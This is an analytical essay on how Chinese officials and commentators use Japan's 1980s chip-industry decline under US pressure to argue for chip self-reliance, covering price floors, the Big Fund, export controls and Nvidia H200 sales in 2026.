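"Destroyed" is too strong in any case. Feng Zhaokui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who blames American pressure, also notes that Japanese companies have over half the market for 14 important chipmaking materials, and that seven of the 15 largest makers of chip equipment in 2018 were Japanese (Feng (2019), in *Japan's chip development history relevant for China*). According to Asia Times, Japan had 15 percent of the world's chip production capacity at the end of 2021, against 11 percent for the United States. Japan's figure includes foreign-owned factories in the country, so it is higher than Japanese companies' share of sales.

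### How price floors helped Japan first and Korea later

The 1986 price floors are the best evidence that American policy helped Japan's competitors, although the floors initially made Japanese companies richer.

Suppose a Japanese company makes a memory chip for $2.00 and, in a price war, sells 100 million of them at $1.80. It loses $20 million. The agreement then obliges it to charge at least $2.16. Even if it now sells only 90 million chips, it makes a profit of $14.4 million. Competitors were unlikely to undercut it because the other Japanese makers had price floors too, MITI was pressing them all to produce less, and most American firms had given up DRAM. Bown writes that some Japanese companies invested such profits in the next generation of chips.

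The price floor did not apply to Korean companies. A newcomer that makes the chip for $2.10 would lose 30 cents on each one at the old price. Once the Japanese have to charge $2.16, it can sell at $2.15 and make 5 cents. The higher price in effect funds the newcomer while it gains the experience that lowers its costs. At the usual 20 percent reduction for each doubling of output, its cost per chip falls to $1.68 after one doubling and about $1.34 after two.

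South Korea's share of American chip imports rose from about 8 percent in 1988 to 15 percent in 1989, though a change in customs categories makes the comparison inexact. Bown says only that the shortage of memory chips "arguably accelerated" the entry of Korean and later Taiwanese firms. Samsung had decided to make DRAMs in 1983, with technology licensed from Micron. *ロバート・ノイスの逆襲* (2013) ("Robert Noyce's counterattack"), an article in a Japanese trade journal, quotes a 1986 conversation in which Noyce, a founder of Intel, said the Korean advance had already spoiled Japan's strategy of selling below cost to win customers and profiting later. The price floors gave Korean companies a better start but ended in 1991, seven years before South Korea overtook Japan.

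Feng goes further and writes that South Korea built up its DRAM industry with strong American support. Licences from American firms did help, but in 1992 the United States imposed anti-dumping duties on Korean DRAMs at the request of Micron, which had licensed its technology to Samsung. Taiwanese makers of another type of memory later faced duties of more than 90 percent. These duties are hard to reconcile with an American plan to replace Japan with South Korea and Taiwan.

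### Two columns from Peking University

One of the more careful Chinese accounts, a July 2019 Peking University column in the business newspaper First Financial Daily (第一财经日报), describes the effect of the trade dispute on Japan's chip industry as "not fundamental". It argues that the industry declined mainly because Japanese companies competed in a way that no longer suited the business.

In steel and cars, Japanese companies had imported mature technology, improved the product and made it more cheaply. Chip technology changed too fast for this. The government's 1976 joint research project made up for this, but it also gave companies less reason to do their own basic research. Hutcheson recalls Noyce making a similar point by comparing the chip business to driving in fog, which is easy while there are taillights ahead to follow.

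The industry then began to separate chip design from manufacturing. Companies such as Qualcomm designed chips but owned no factories, while the Taiwanese company TSMC made chips to other firms' designs. Japanese companies were good at controlling costs across a production chain they owned themselves, but this skill was now worth much less. The columnist's most direct evidence is that Korean and Taiwanese chips replaced Japanese ones from the late 1980s, although the United States had started the dispute.

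That evidence is weaker than it looks. Price floors on Japanese chips could help a Korean company as easily as an American one, and American firms did gain in the chip market as a whole. The argument about integrated companies is also incomplete. The column counts Intel as a design company, but Intel ran its own factories and led the world in chip sales in both 2000 and 2010. Samsung, which took much of the memory market, also made its own chips and was part of a large electronics group, much like its Japanese rivals. The split between design and manufacture better explains why Japan produced no Qualcomm or TSMC than how it lost the DRAM market.

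Negrine and colleagues fill much of that gap. Japanese companies built durable, high-quality memory for mainframes, but the growth of the 1990s was in personal computers, whose makers wanted cheap chips for machines with short lives. After Japan's financial crash, its chip makers also had trouble raising money just as Korean and Taiwanese firms were greatly increasing their investment. Japanese companies did offer contract manufacturing, but they asked for so much detail about the chips that customers feared for their designs. TSMC's customers had less reason to worry because its charter stopped it from selling chips of its own. New companies might have adapted better, but Japan had few. In 2004 it had more than 50 electronics companies with over $1 billion in revenue, all founded before 1968.

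The second column, in First Financial Daily (August 2022), also says that Japanese companies failed to adapt, but it argues that American policy caused much of the change they faced and some of their difficulty in adapting. In 1987, fourteen American chip companies and a Pentagon research agency formed Sematech, a joint research body that helped standardize chipmaking equipment. Standard equipment made it easier for low-cost newcomers to enter the DRAM business. American research also encouraged a move towards chips that combine many functions, which reduced the importance of DRAM. The columnist writes that Washington kept Japanese companies out of the research that might have helped them respond.

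The best-known example is extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints circuit patterns with light of very short wavelength and is now essential for the most advanced chips. Intel and other American companies worked on it with US government laboratories from 1997 to 2003. They let ASML, a Dutch maker of lithography machines, join the project but excluded its Japanese rival Nikon.

The exclusion was real, but it came too late to explain most of the decline. ASML did not have a machine ready for mass production until 2015, by which time Japan had already lost most of its share. The 2019 column also mentions that ASML had beaten Nikon with machines using an earlier kind of light, for which no American consortium was responsible. Japan was not wholly shut out of the technology either. Negrine and colleagues describe a government-backed project at Tsukuba, north-east of Tokyo, that failed to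 keep Nikon and Canon competitive but helped Japanese materials companies that still supply the industry.

The 2022 column also claims, without citing any document, that Washington pressed MITI to stay out of all silicon research as part of the trade deal. Makimoto does describe fifteen years without a joint government-industry project, and he links this gap to American criticism of "Japan Inc." But he dates its start to 1980, six years before the agreement.

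Neither column has a byline on the university's website. They may have different authors, so the change of emphasis between 2019 and 2022 is not evidence that anyone changed their mind.

### How much the pressure mattered

People who disagree about why Japan's chip industry declined usually argue that American pressure was the main cause, that it worsened a decline that had internal causes, or that it hardly mattered.

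People outside China also believe that American pressure was the main cause. In April 2022 Tamura Tomoko, a Communist member of Japan's upper house, blamed the 1986 agreement for the industry's downfall. Prime Minister Kishida Fumio replied that the decline had come with the agreement "as a trigger", according to Japan Press Weekly's *US pressure leads to downfall of Japan's semiconductor industry* (2022). The price floors and the purchases of foreign chips are the best evidence for this view, but the timing counts most strongly against it. Its defenders can reply that a company that loses customers in 1991 may be unable to pay for a new factory in 1996. That is reasonable, but a longer delay makes it more likely that other causes contributed.

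Asia Times takes nearly the opposite position and attributes the decline to "deficiencies in their business models, not US policy." Its strongest point responds to Global Times, which had written that the United States used export restrictions on Japan similar to today's. Asia Times replies that Washington never limited sales of chips, design software or chipmaking equipment to Japan and always wanted to sell it more chips. Nishimura (2021), in *日本電子産業の衰退に何を学ぶか* ("What to learn from the decline of Japan's electronics industry"), also holds the companies responsible, writing that they chose decline because they disliked the new division between design and manufacture.

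Asia Times is wrong that the American negotiations "largely failed." Foreign firms reached their target of 20 percent of the Japanese market, so Japanese makers' share at home fell from about 90 percent to 80, a loss of roughly one sale in nine. They might have lost some of those sales anyway, because personal computers needed American microprocessors. But Makimoto recalls that the government pressed Japanese companies hard to buy foreign chips in place of Japanese ones, and he thinks they kept doing so after the agreement ended.

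The evidence best supports the middle position, that the pressure made an internal decline worse. Makimoto lists seven causes, and the agreement comes up only in his discussion of government policy. In *半導体産業における日本勢の盛衰要因を探る* ("Exploring the causes of the rise and fall of Japan's semiconductor makers"), the economist Chuma Hiroyuki treats the agreement as part of one of three large causes, and the other two are changes in technology. Bown's account of the price floors shows how the agreement could have hurt Japanese chipmakers, but nobody has measured how much of Japan's lost market share the floors explain. Any estimate would also have to allow for the duties Japan avoided by signing. Those duties would also have raised the American price of Japanese chips, but the extra money would have gone to the US Treasury instead of Japanese companies.

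## The lessons drawn for Chinese chip policy

Chinese officials and commentators use the Japanese case to support three pieces of advice. China should not give way to American pressure, because concessions bring further demands. Japan should not help Washington treat China the way Washington once treated Japan. And China should build a complete chip industry of its own. Each may be good advice even if their account of what happened to Japan is wrong.

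### Refusing to give way

Zhang Monan, a researcher at the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a Beijing think tank, made an early version of this argument in June 2018, as the risk of a trade war grew. Zhang wrote in Caixin Global's *China Has to Learn From Past U.S. Trade War With Japan* that Washington was repeating its 1980s tactics and that the two countries' demands were "fundamentally irreconcilable". American demands on Japan had grown from limiting particular goods to opening whole markets, so Zhang advised China to prepare for a long contest. Zhang also recommended that China list the core technologies it had not yet mastered and use the crisis to drive reform at home.

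Some of Zhang's history is doubtful. Zhang puts Japan's share of world chip production at 20 percent in 1987, but by the usual counts its market share was about 50 percent in 1988. Zhang also presents it as the general consensus that the 1986 agreement let South Korea and Taiwan overtake Japan, which goes beyond the evidence. The forecast of a long contest has proved much more accurate.

The foreign ministry was blunter in April 2025, when American tariffs on Chinese goods stood at 145 percent and Chinese tariffs on American goods at 125 percent. It released a video called "Never Kneel Down!", whose narrator warns that "kneeling only invites more bullying" (Goldman 2025, *China sends stern video message to Trump on trade war*). The narrator blames American aggression for ruining Toshiba and the French company Alstom, and for Japan's "decades of anemic growth". Toshiba is a poor example, since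 it remained one of the world's largest chip makers long after the American sanctions.

Japan's experience gives the ministry's view some support, since the 1987 tariffs and the published market-share target of 1991 both came after Japan had made concessions. But Washington imposed the tariffs to punish what it saw as broken promises, and the concessions had spared Japan heavy anti-dumping duties.

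China can also refuse more American demands than Japan could, because it does not rely on the United States for its defence. Later in 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Supporters of the hard line can see this as a reward for firmness. However, AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also lobbied for this decision for months.

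### Asking Japan not to help

The Biden administration announced its export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools on October 7, 2022. The controls would have been much less effective if Chinese factories could have bought similar tools from Japan, so Washington pressed Tokyo to join. Within a month, Zhang Zhouxiang (2022) reminded Japanese officials of the 1986 agreement in a China Daily column titled *Dancing with the wolf is not going to help you, dear Japan*. Zhang blamed American anti-dumping measures and tariffs for the whole fall in Japan's market share.

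In March 2023 Japan announced controls on 23 types of advanced chipmaking equipment. On April 2 Qin Gang, then China's foreign minister, met his Japanese counterpart, Hayashi Yoshimasa, in Beijing. According to Global Times' *China calls on Japan, which has been bullied by the US* (2023), Qin said that the United States had brutally suppressed Japan's chip industry and was now using the same tactics on China. He said that Japan still felt the pain and should not help to inflict it on others, and that the blockade would only strengthen China's resolve to become self-reliant.

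Hayashi answered on legal grounds and did not address the 1980s. He told reporters that the restrictions were "consistent with international rules" and "not aimed at a specific country", according to DW's *Japan and China's foreign ministers discuss disputes* (2023).

On April 28 China's ambassador to Japan, Wu Jianghao, told journalists in Tokyo that Japan had suffered "unjust and cruel suppression" and should not become America's accomplice. If it did, he warned, it would lose both the Chinese market and the future of its own chip industry. In *Chinese ambassador warns Japan of working with US on chip export curbs*, China Daily itself, rather than the ambassador, links the Plaza Accord to Japan's "lost three decades".

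An obvious weakness of the moral appeal is that Japan's past quarrel with Washington does not settle how Japan should deal with China. Four months earlier, Japan had described China as its "greatest strategic challenge" in its National Security Strategy. Wu's warning about the Chinese market also threatened Japan with the kind of economic pressure he was condemning.

His commercial argument is stronger, and some Japanese analysts had already made a similar one. In *中国製造 2025・半導体の潜在力を考える* ("Considering the potential of Made in China 2025 and semiconductors"), an April 2019 paper for a Tokyo think tank, 江藤 (Eto) recalled that Japan's chip equipment makers had started out behind American imports and became world leaders by working with demanding Japanese chip makers. China was by then the second-largest buyer of chipmaking equipment, and Eto warned that its equipment makers could improve in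 the same way. A Chinese factory that cannot buy Japanese machines has good reason to help a local supplier improve.

Still, Beijing had been promoting domestic tools since well before 2023. Japanese companies would probably have lost part of the Chinese market anyway, and the controls may mainly have made this happen sooner.

### Building the whole industry at home

In 2025 China Machine Press published a Chinese translation of a history of Japanese chips by Makimoto Tsugio, the industry veteran who gives seven causes for Japan's decline. Three people wrote prefaces and nine others wrote comments for the back cover. Makimoto (2025) posted Japanese translations of all twelve texts, which he made with an AI tool, so their general sense is more reliable than their exact wording. He found the Chinese title, roughly "Chip Competition", a little sensational and attributed it to the current friction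 with the United States.

The endorsers disagree about what went wrong in Japan. Zhu Jing, of the Beijing Semiconductor Industry Association, thinks Washington used every available means to suppress Japan's industry and is now reusing its old methods through tariffs. Liu Yuanchao, a vice-chairman of the national industry association, blames Japanese companies for investing too much, competing too hard on price and adapting too slowly when the market changed. In his preface, he also mentions the recovery of American technology and a change in American strategy, but he says little about bullying.

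Yet Liu concludes that China must become better at independent innovation, which people who blame Washington usually recommend too. In another preface, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences calls for a complete industry chain, with domestic firms at every stage from design software to finished chips. Liu Weiping, who chairs the design-software company Empyrean, wants China to develop more of its own design software, and he may well be right, though his company would benefit. Endorsements are also meant to sell a book, so they are better evidence of which lessons are popular in the industry than of anyone's considered view of Japan.

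The goal is also government policy. In the five-year plan that China adopted in March 2026, the planners call for innovation along the whole electronics industry chain and for faster progress on key components and special materials. An industry newspaper reprinted the plan's chip passages in a special issue.

Japan is an awkward model for this policy, because its integrated electronics companies still lost the memory market. Doing everything at home also has a technical drawback, because small losses at each step compound. If a wafer (the silicon disc on which a factory prints chips) passes through four domestic machines, and each ruins 5 percent of the wafers that a foreign machine would have handled correctly, only about 81 of every 100 survive.

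Paul Nadeau, an American political scientist in Tokyo, makes a broader objection in the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Looking back 20 years to learn lessons from the U.S.-Japan chip war*. He thinks even a country with China's talent and money will probably stay behind if it lacks access to foreign innovation or cannot pick the right companies to support.

Supporters of a complete chain can reply that Japan was never banned from buying foreign tools. A Chinese company may have to choose between a poor domestic machine and none, in which case 81 good wafers are much better than zero. That is a good argument, but it rests on the export controls and would be just as good if Japan's chip industry had never declined.

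### Whether Japan inspired the Big Fund

China's main instrument for financing its chip makers is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. It mostly buys shares in companies instead of giving them grants. The government set it up in three phases:

| Phase | Date of registration | Registered capital |
|---|---|---|
| One | September 26, 2014 | 98.72 billion yuan |
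| Two | October 22, 2019 | 204.15 billion yuan |
| Three | May 24, 2024 | 344 billion yuan |

The phase one figures come from the fund's 2016 shareholding disclosure. The finance ministry was the largest shareholder, with 36 percent, and the state tobacco company held 11 percent. Some accounts give a larger sum for this phase because the fund raised more than its registered capital. Shine's *More cash promised to China's IC fund* (2016) reports 120 billion yuan at the start and 138.7 billion later. The phase two figures in a 2019 brokerage report and the phase three figures in China Daily (2024) both come from the official company register. Six state banks promised 114 billion yuan toward phase three, and Bank of China's *Announcement on External Investment* confirms its own share of 21.5 billion.

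The fund dates from 2014, eight years before the 2022 controls, so they cannot have been the reason for it. Japan's experience in the 1980s could have been, but the national guidelines of June 2014, in which the government announced the fund, mention neither Japan nor the United States. The guidelines say that chip makers struggle to raise money, that innovation is weak, that producers are out of touch with demand, and that China relies too heavily on imported chips to be able to protect its information security.

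Other evidence from the time supports the same conclusion. China spent $232.2 billion on imported chips in 2013, more than the $219.6 billion it spent on imported oil, according to a China Daily text carried by TMCnet (2014). China Daily's *China sets up investment fund for integrated circuit industry* (2014) reported that the industry ministry spoke of increasing production and encouraging mergers when it announced the fund in October 2014.

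In April 2016, Xi Jinping argued on security grounds that relying on foreign components was like building a house on someone else's foundations. Wang Yangyuan, a chip scientist at Peking University, quotes the passage in *发展中国集成电路产业的"中国梦"* ("The 'Chinese dream' of developing China's chip industry", 2019). He adds the fear of foreign surveillance, but he doesn't mention Japan either. He takes his warning from China's own state chip projects of the 1990s, which took so long to approve that the market had moved on before production started. China had plenty of such experience, since its government chip programmes go back to the 1950s, according to *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (VerWey, 2019).

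The early fund does not look like an attempt to do without foreign partners. The 2014 guidelines invite foreign companies to do research and manufacturing in China. In 2016 the fund agreed to take a stake of about 15 percent in a chip packaging company whose second-largest shareholder was Fujitsu's Chinese subsidiary. Fujitsu was one of the Japanese firms in the research project of the 1970s. According to the brokerage report, only 6 percent of phase one investment went to equipment and materials, while 67 percent went to chip manufacturing. A planner who had studied Japan's decline might have invested more in equipment and materials, where Japanese firms stayed strong.

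One passage in the guidelines does recall Japan. Companies, universities and institutes would do joint research on basic technologies before competing over products, much as Japanese firms did in 1976. But American companies did something similar in Sematech, so the resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing from Japan. Eto believes that China studies the US–Japan chip dispute to avoid repeating it, which is plausible, but this is an outside analyst's inference, not a Chinese planner's account.

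There is therefore little direct evidence that the Japanese case motivated the fund, but the case's influence on the later phases is harder to rule out. Eto dates the start of fundraising for phase two to 2018, the year Washington barred American firms from supplying the Chinese telecoms company ZTE and Zhang Monan published the warning about Japan. By 2024 the controls were clearly part of the discussion, and Caixin Global's *How to better mobilize private investment in the chip sector* (2024) connects phase three with "external blockades" and describes its mission as different from that of the earlier phases.

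In *注册资本3440亿元!国家大基金三期来了* ("Registered capital of 344 billion yuan: phase three of the Big Fund is here"), a report by 倪 (Ni Hao) in the Chinese-language Global Times, some experts denied that American pressure was the reason for the fund's third phase and said China would have needed it anyway. On the available evidence, commentators have used Japan mainly to justify a policy of self-reliance that the government had adopted for other reasons.

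### How the two cases differ

Washington used the 1986 agreement to press Japan to buy more American chips, whereas its controls since 2022 are meant to stop American companies, and some foreign ones, from selling their best chips and tools to China.

This difference weakens the warning against concessions. Japan could satisfy Washington by raising prices and buying foreign chips, and the two governments could measure the result, but the export controls give China no such target. Even if Beijing bought every American chip on offer, it still would not get the ones Washington considers too dangerous to sell.

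American motives also differed, according to Nadeau. Japan was a treaty ally that did not seek to rival American military power, and Washington's main security worry was that the Pentagon would come to depend on foreign suppliers. He writes that the Biden administration no longer thought staying ahead of China was enough and considered it vital to hold the country back in technology with military uses. Because Beijing deliberately combines civilian and military development, controls with a military purpose also affect much of the civilian economy. American officials denied that they wanted to stop China's growth.

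The containment reading fits the present controls better than it fits the 1986 agreement, though its supporters usually cite the agreement as proof. Anyone who wants to show that Washington is trying to slow China's chip industry can cite the controls. The comparison with Japan also implies that such a policy succeeds, which is much harder to prove. Nadeau himself credits American innovation and the collapse of Japan's bubble, not the chip agreements, with ending the Japanese challenge.

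The effects on local companies also differ. The 1986 price floors gave Japan's foreign competitors room to grow. Export controls, by contrast, take foreign suppliers out of the Chinese market, which helps Chinese chip makers find customers but makes it harder to get the tools they need to supply those customers.

### Nvidia's chips and domestic substitutes in late 2026

The United States eased its rules on the H200 in January 2026 and approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter ending October 25. On November 17 Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

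Beijing had also been limiting the trade. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Even if all ten approved buyers had received that many, the total would be about a sixth of the stock in Hong Kong.

In 2026 Washington was willing to license a powerful American chip, with a 25 percent tariff, but Beijing held its own companies back from buying it so that they would depend less on American technology. This is closer to the American complaint of 1985 about access to Japanese customers than to a blockade.

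Washington has also tightened some rules. On November 16 it began requiring licences for some advanced chips going to five other countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and in some cases when data centres abroad rent computing power to Chinese companies. In Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research academy, described a cycle in which the United States relaxes its controls for a while and then revokes the licences. If he is right, Chinese companies have reason to switch to domestic chips even when they can buy American ones.

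How easily companies can switch to Chinese chips depends on the task. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told the newspaper that chips from Huawei and Cambricon can already do much of the work of running a finished AI model. Training a new one is harder, because thousands of chips must exchange data quickly and work together reliably for months, and engineers must rewrite software for the new hardware. Chen thought the Nvidia chips already in China could support companies' current operations for another six to twelve months. This is fairly candid for a newspaper that strongly favours self-reliance.

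Neither Huo nor Chen mentions Japan, nor does the rest of the article. In China Daily's *Restrictive policy destabilizes industry and supply chains* (2026), published on November 4, Li Yang also criticizes the controls without referring to the 1980s. His main example is the South Korean chip maker SK Hynix, which wants American permission to equip its factory in the Chinese city of Dalian and says the revenue would help pay for new plants in New York. Two articles are a small sample, and the Japanese comparison was common in the same year's dispute over the yuan. In that dispute, however, European politicians had proposed a new Plaza Accord by name, which more or less invited a reply about Japan. Writers on the chip controls can now cite several years of Chinese experience instead.
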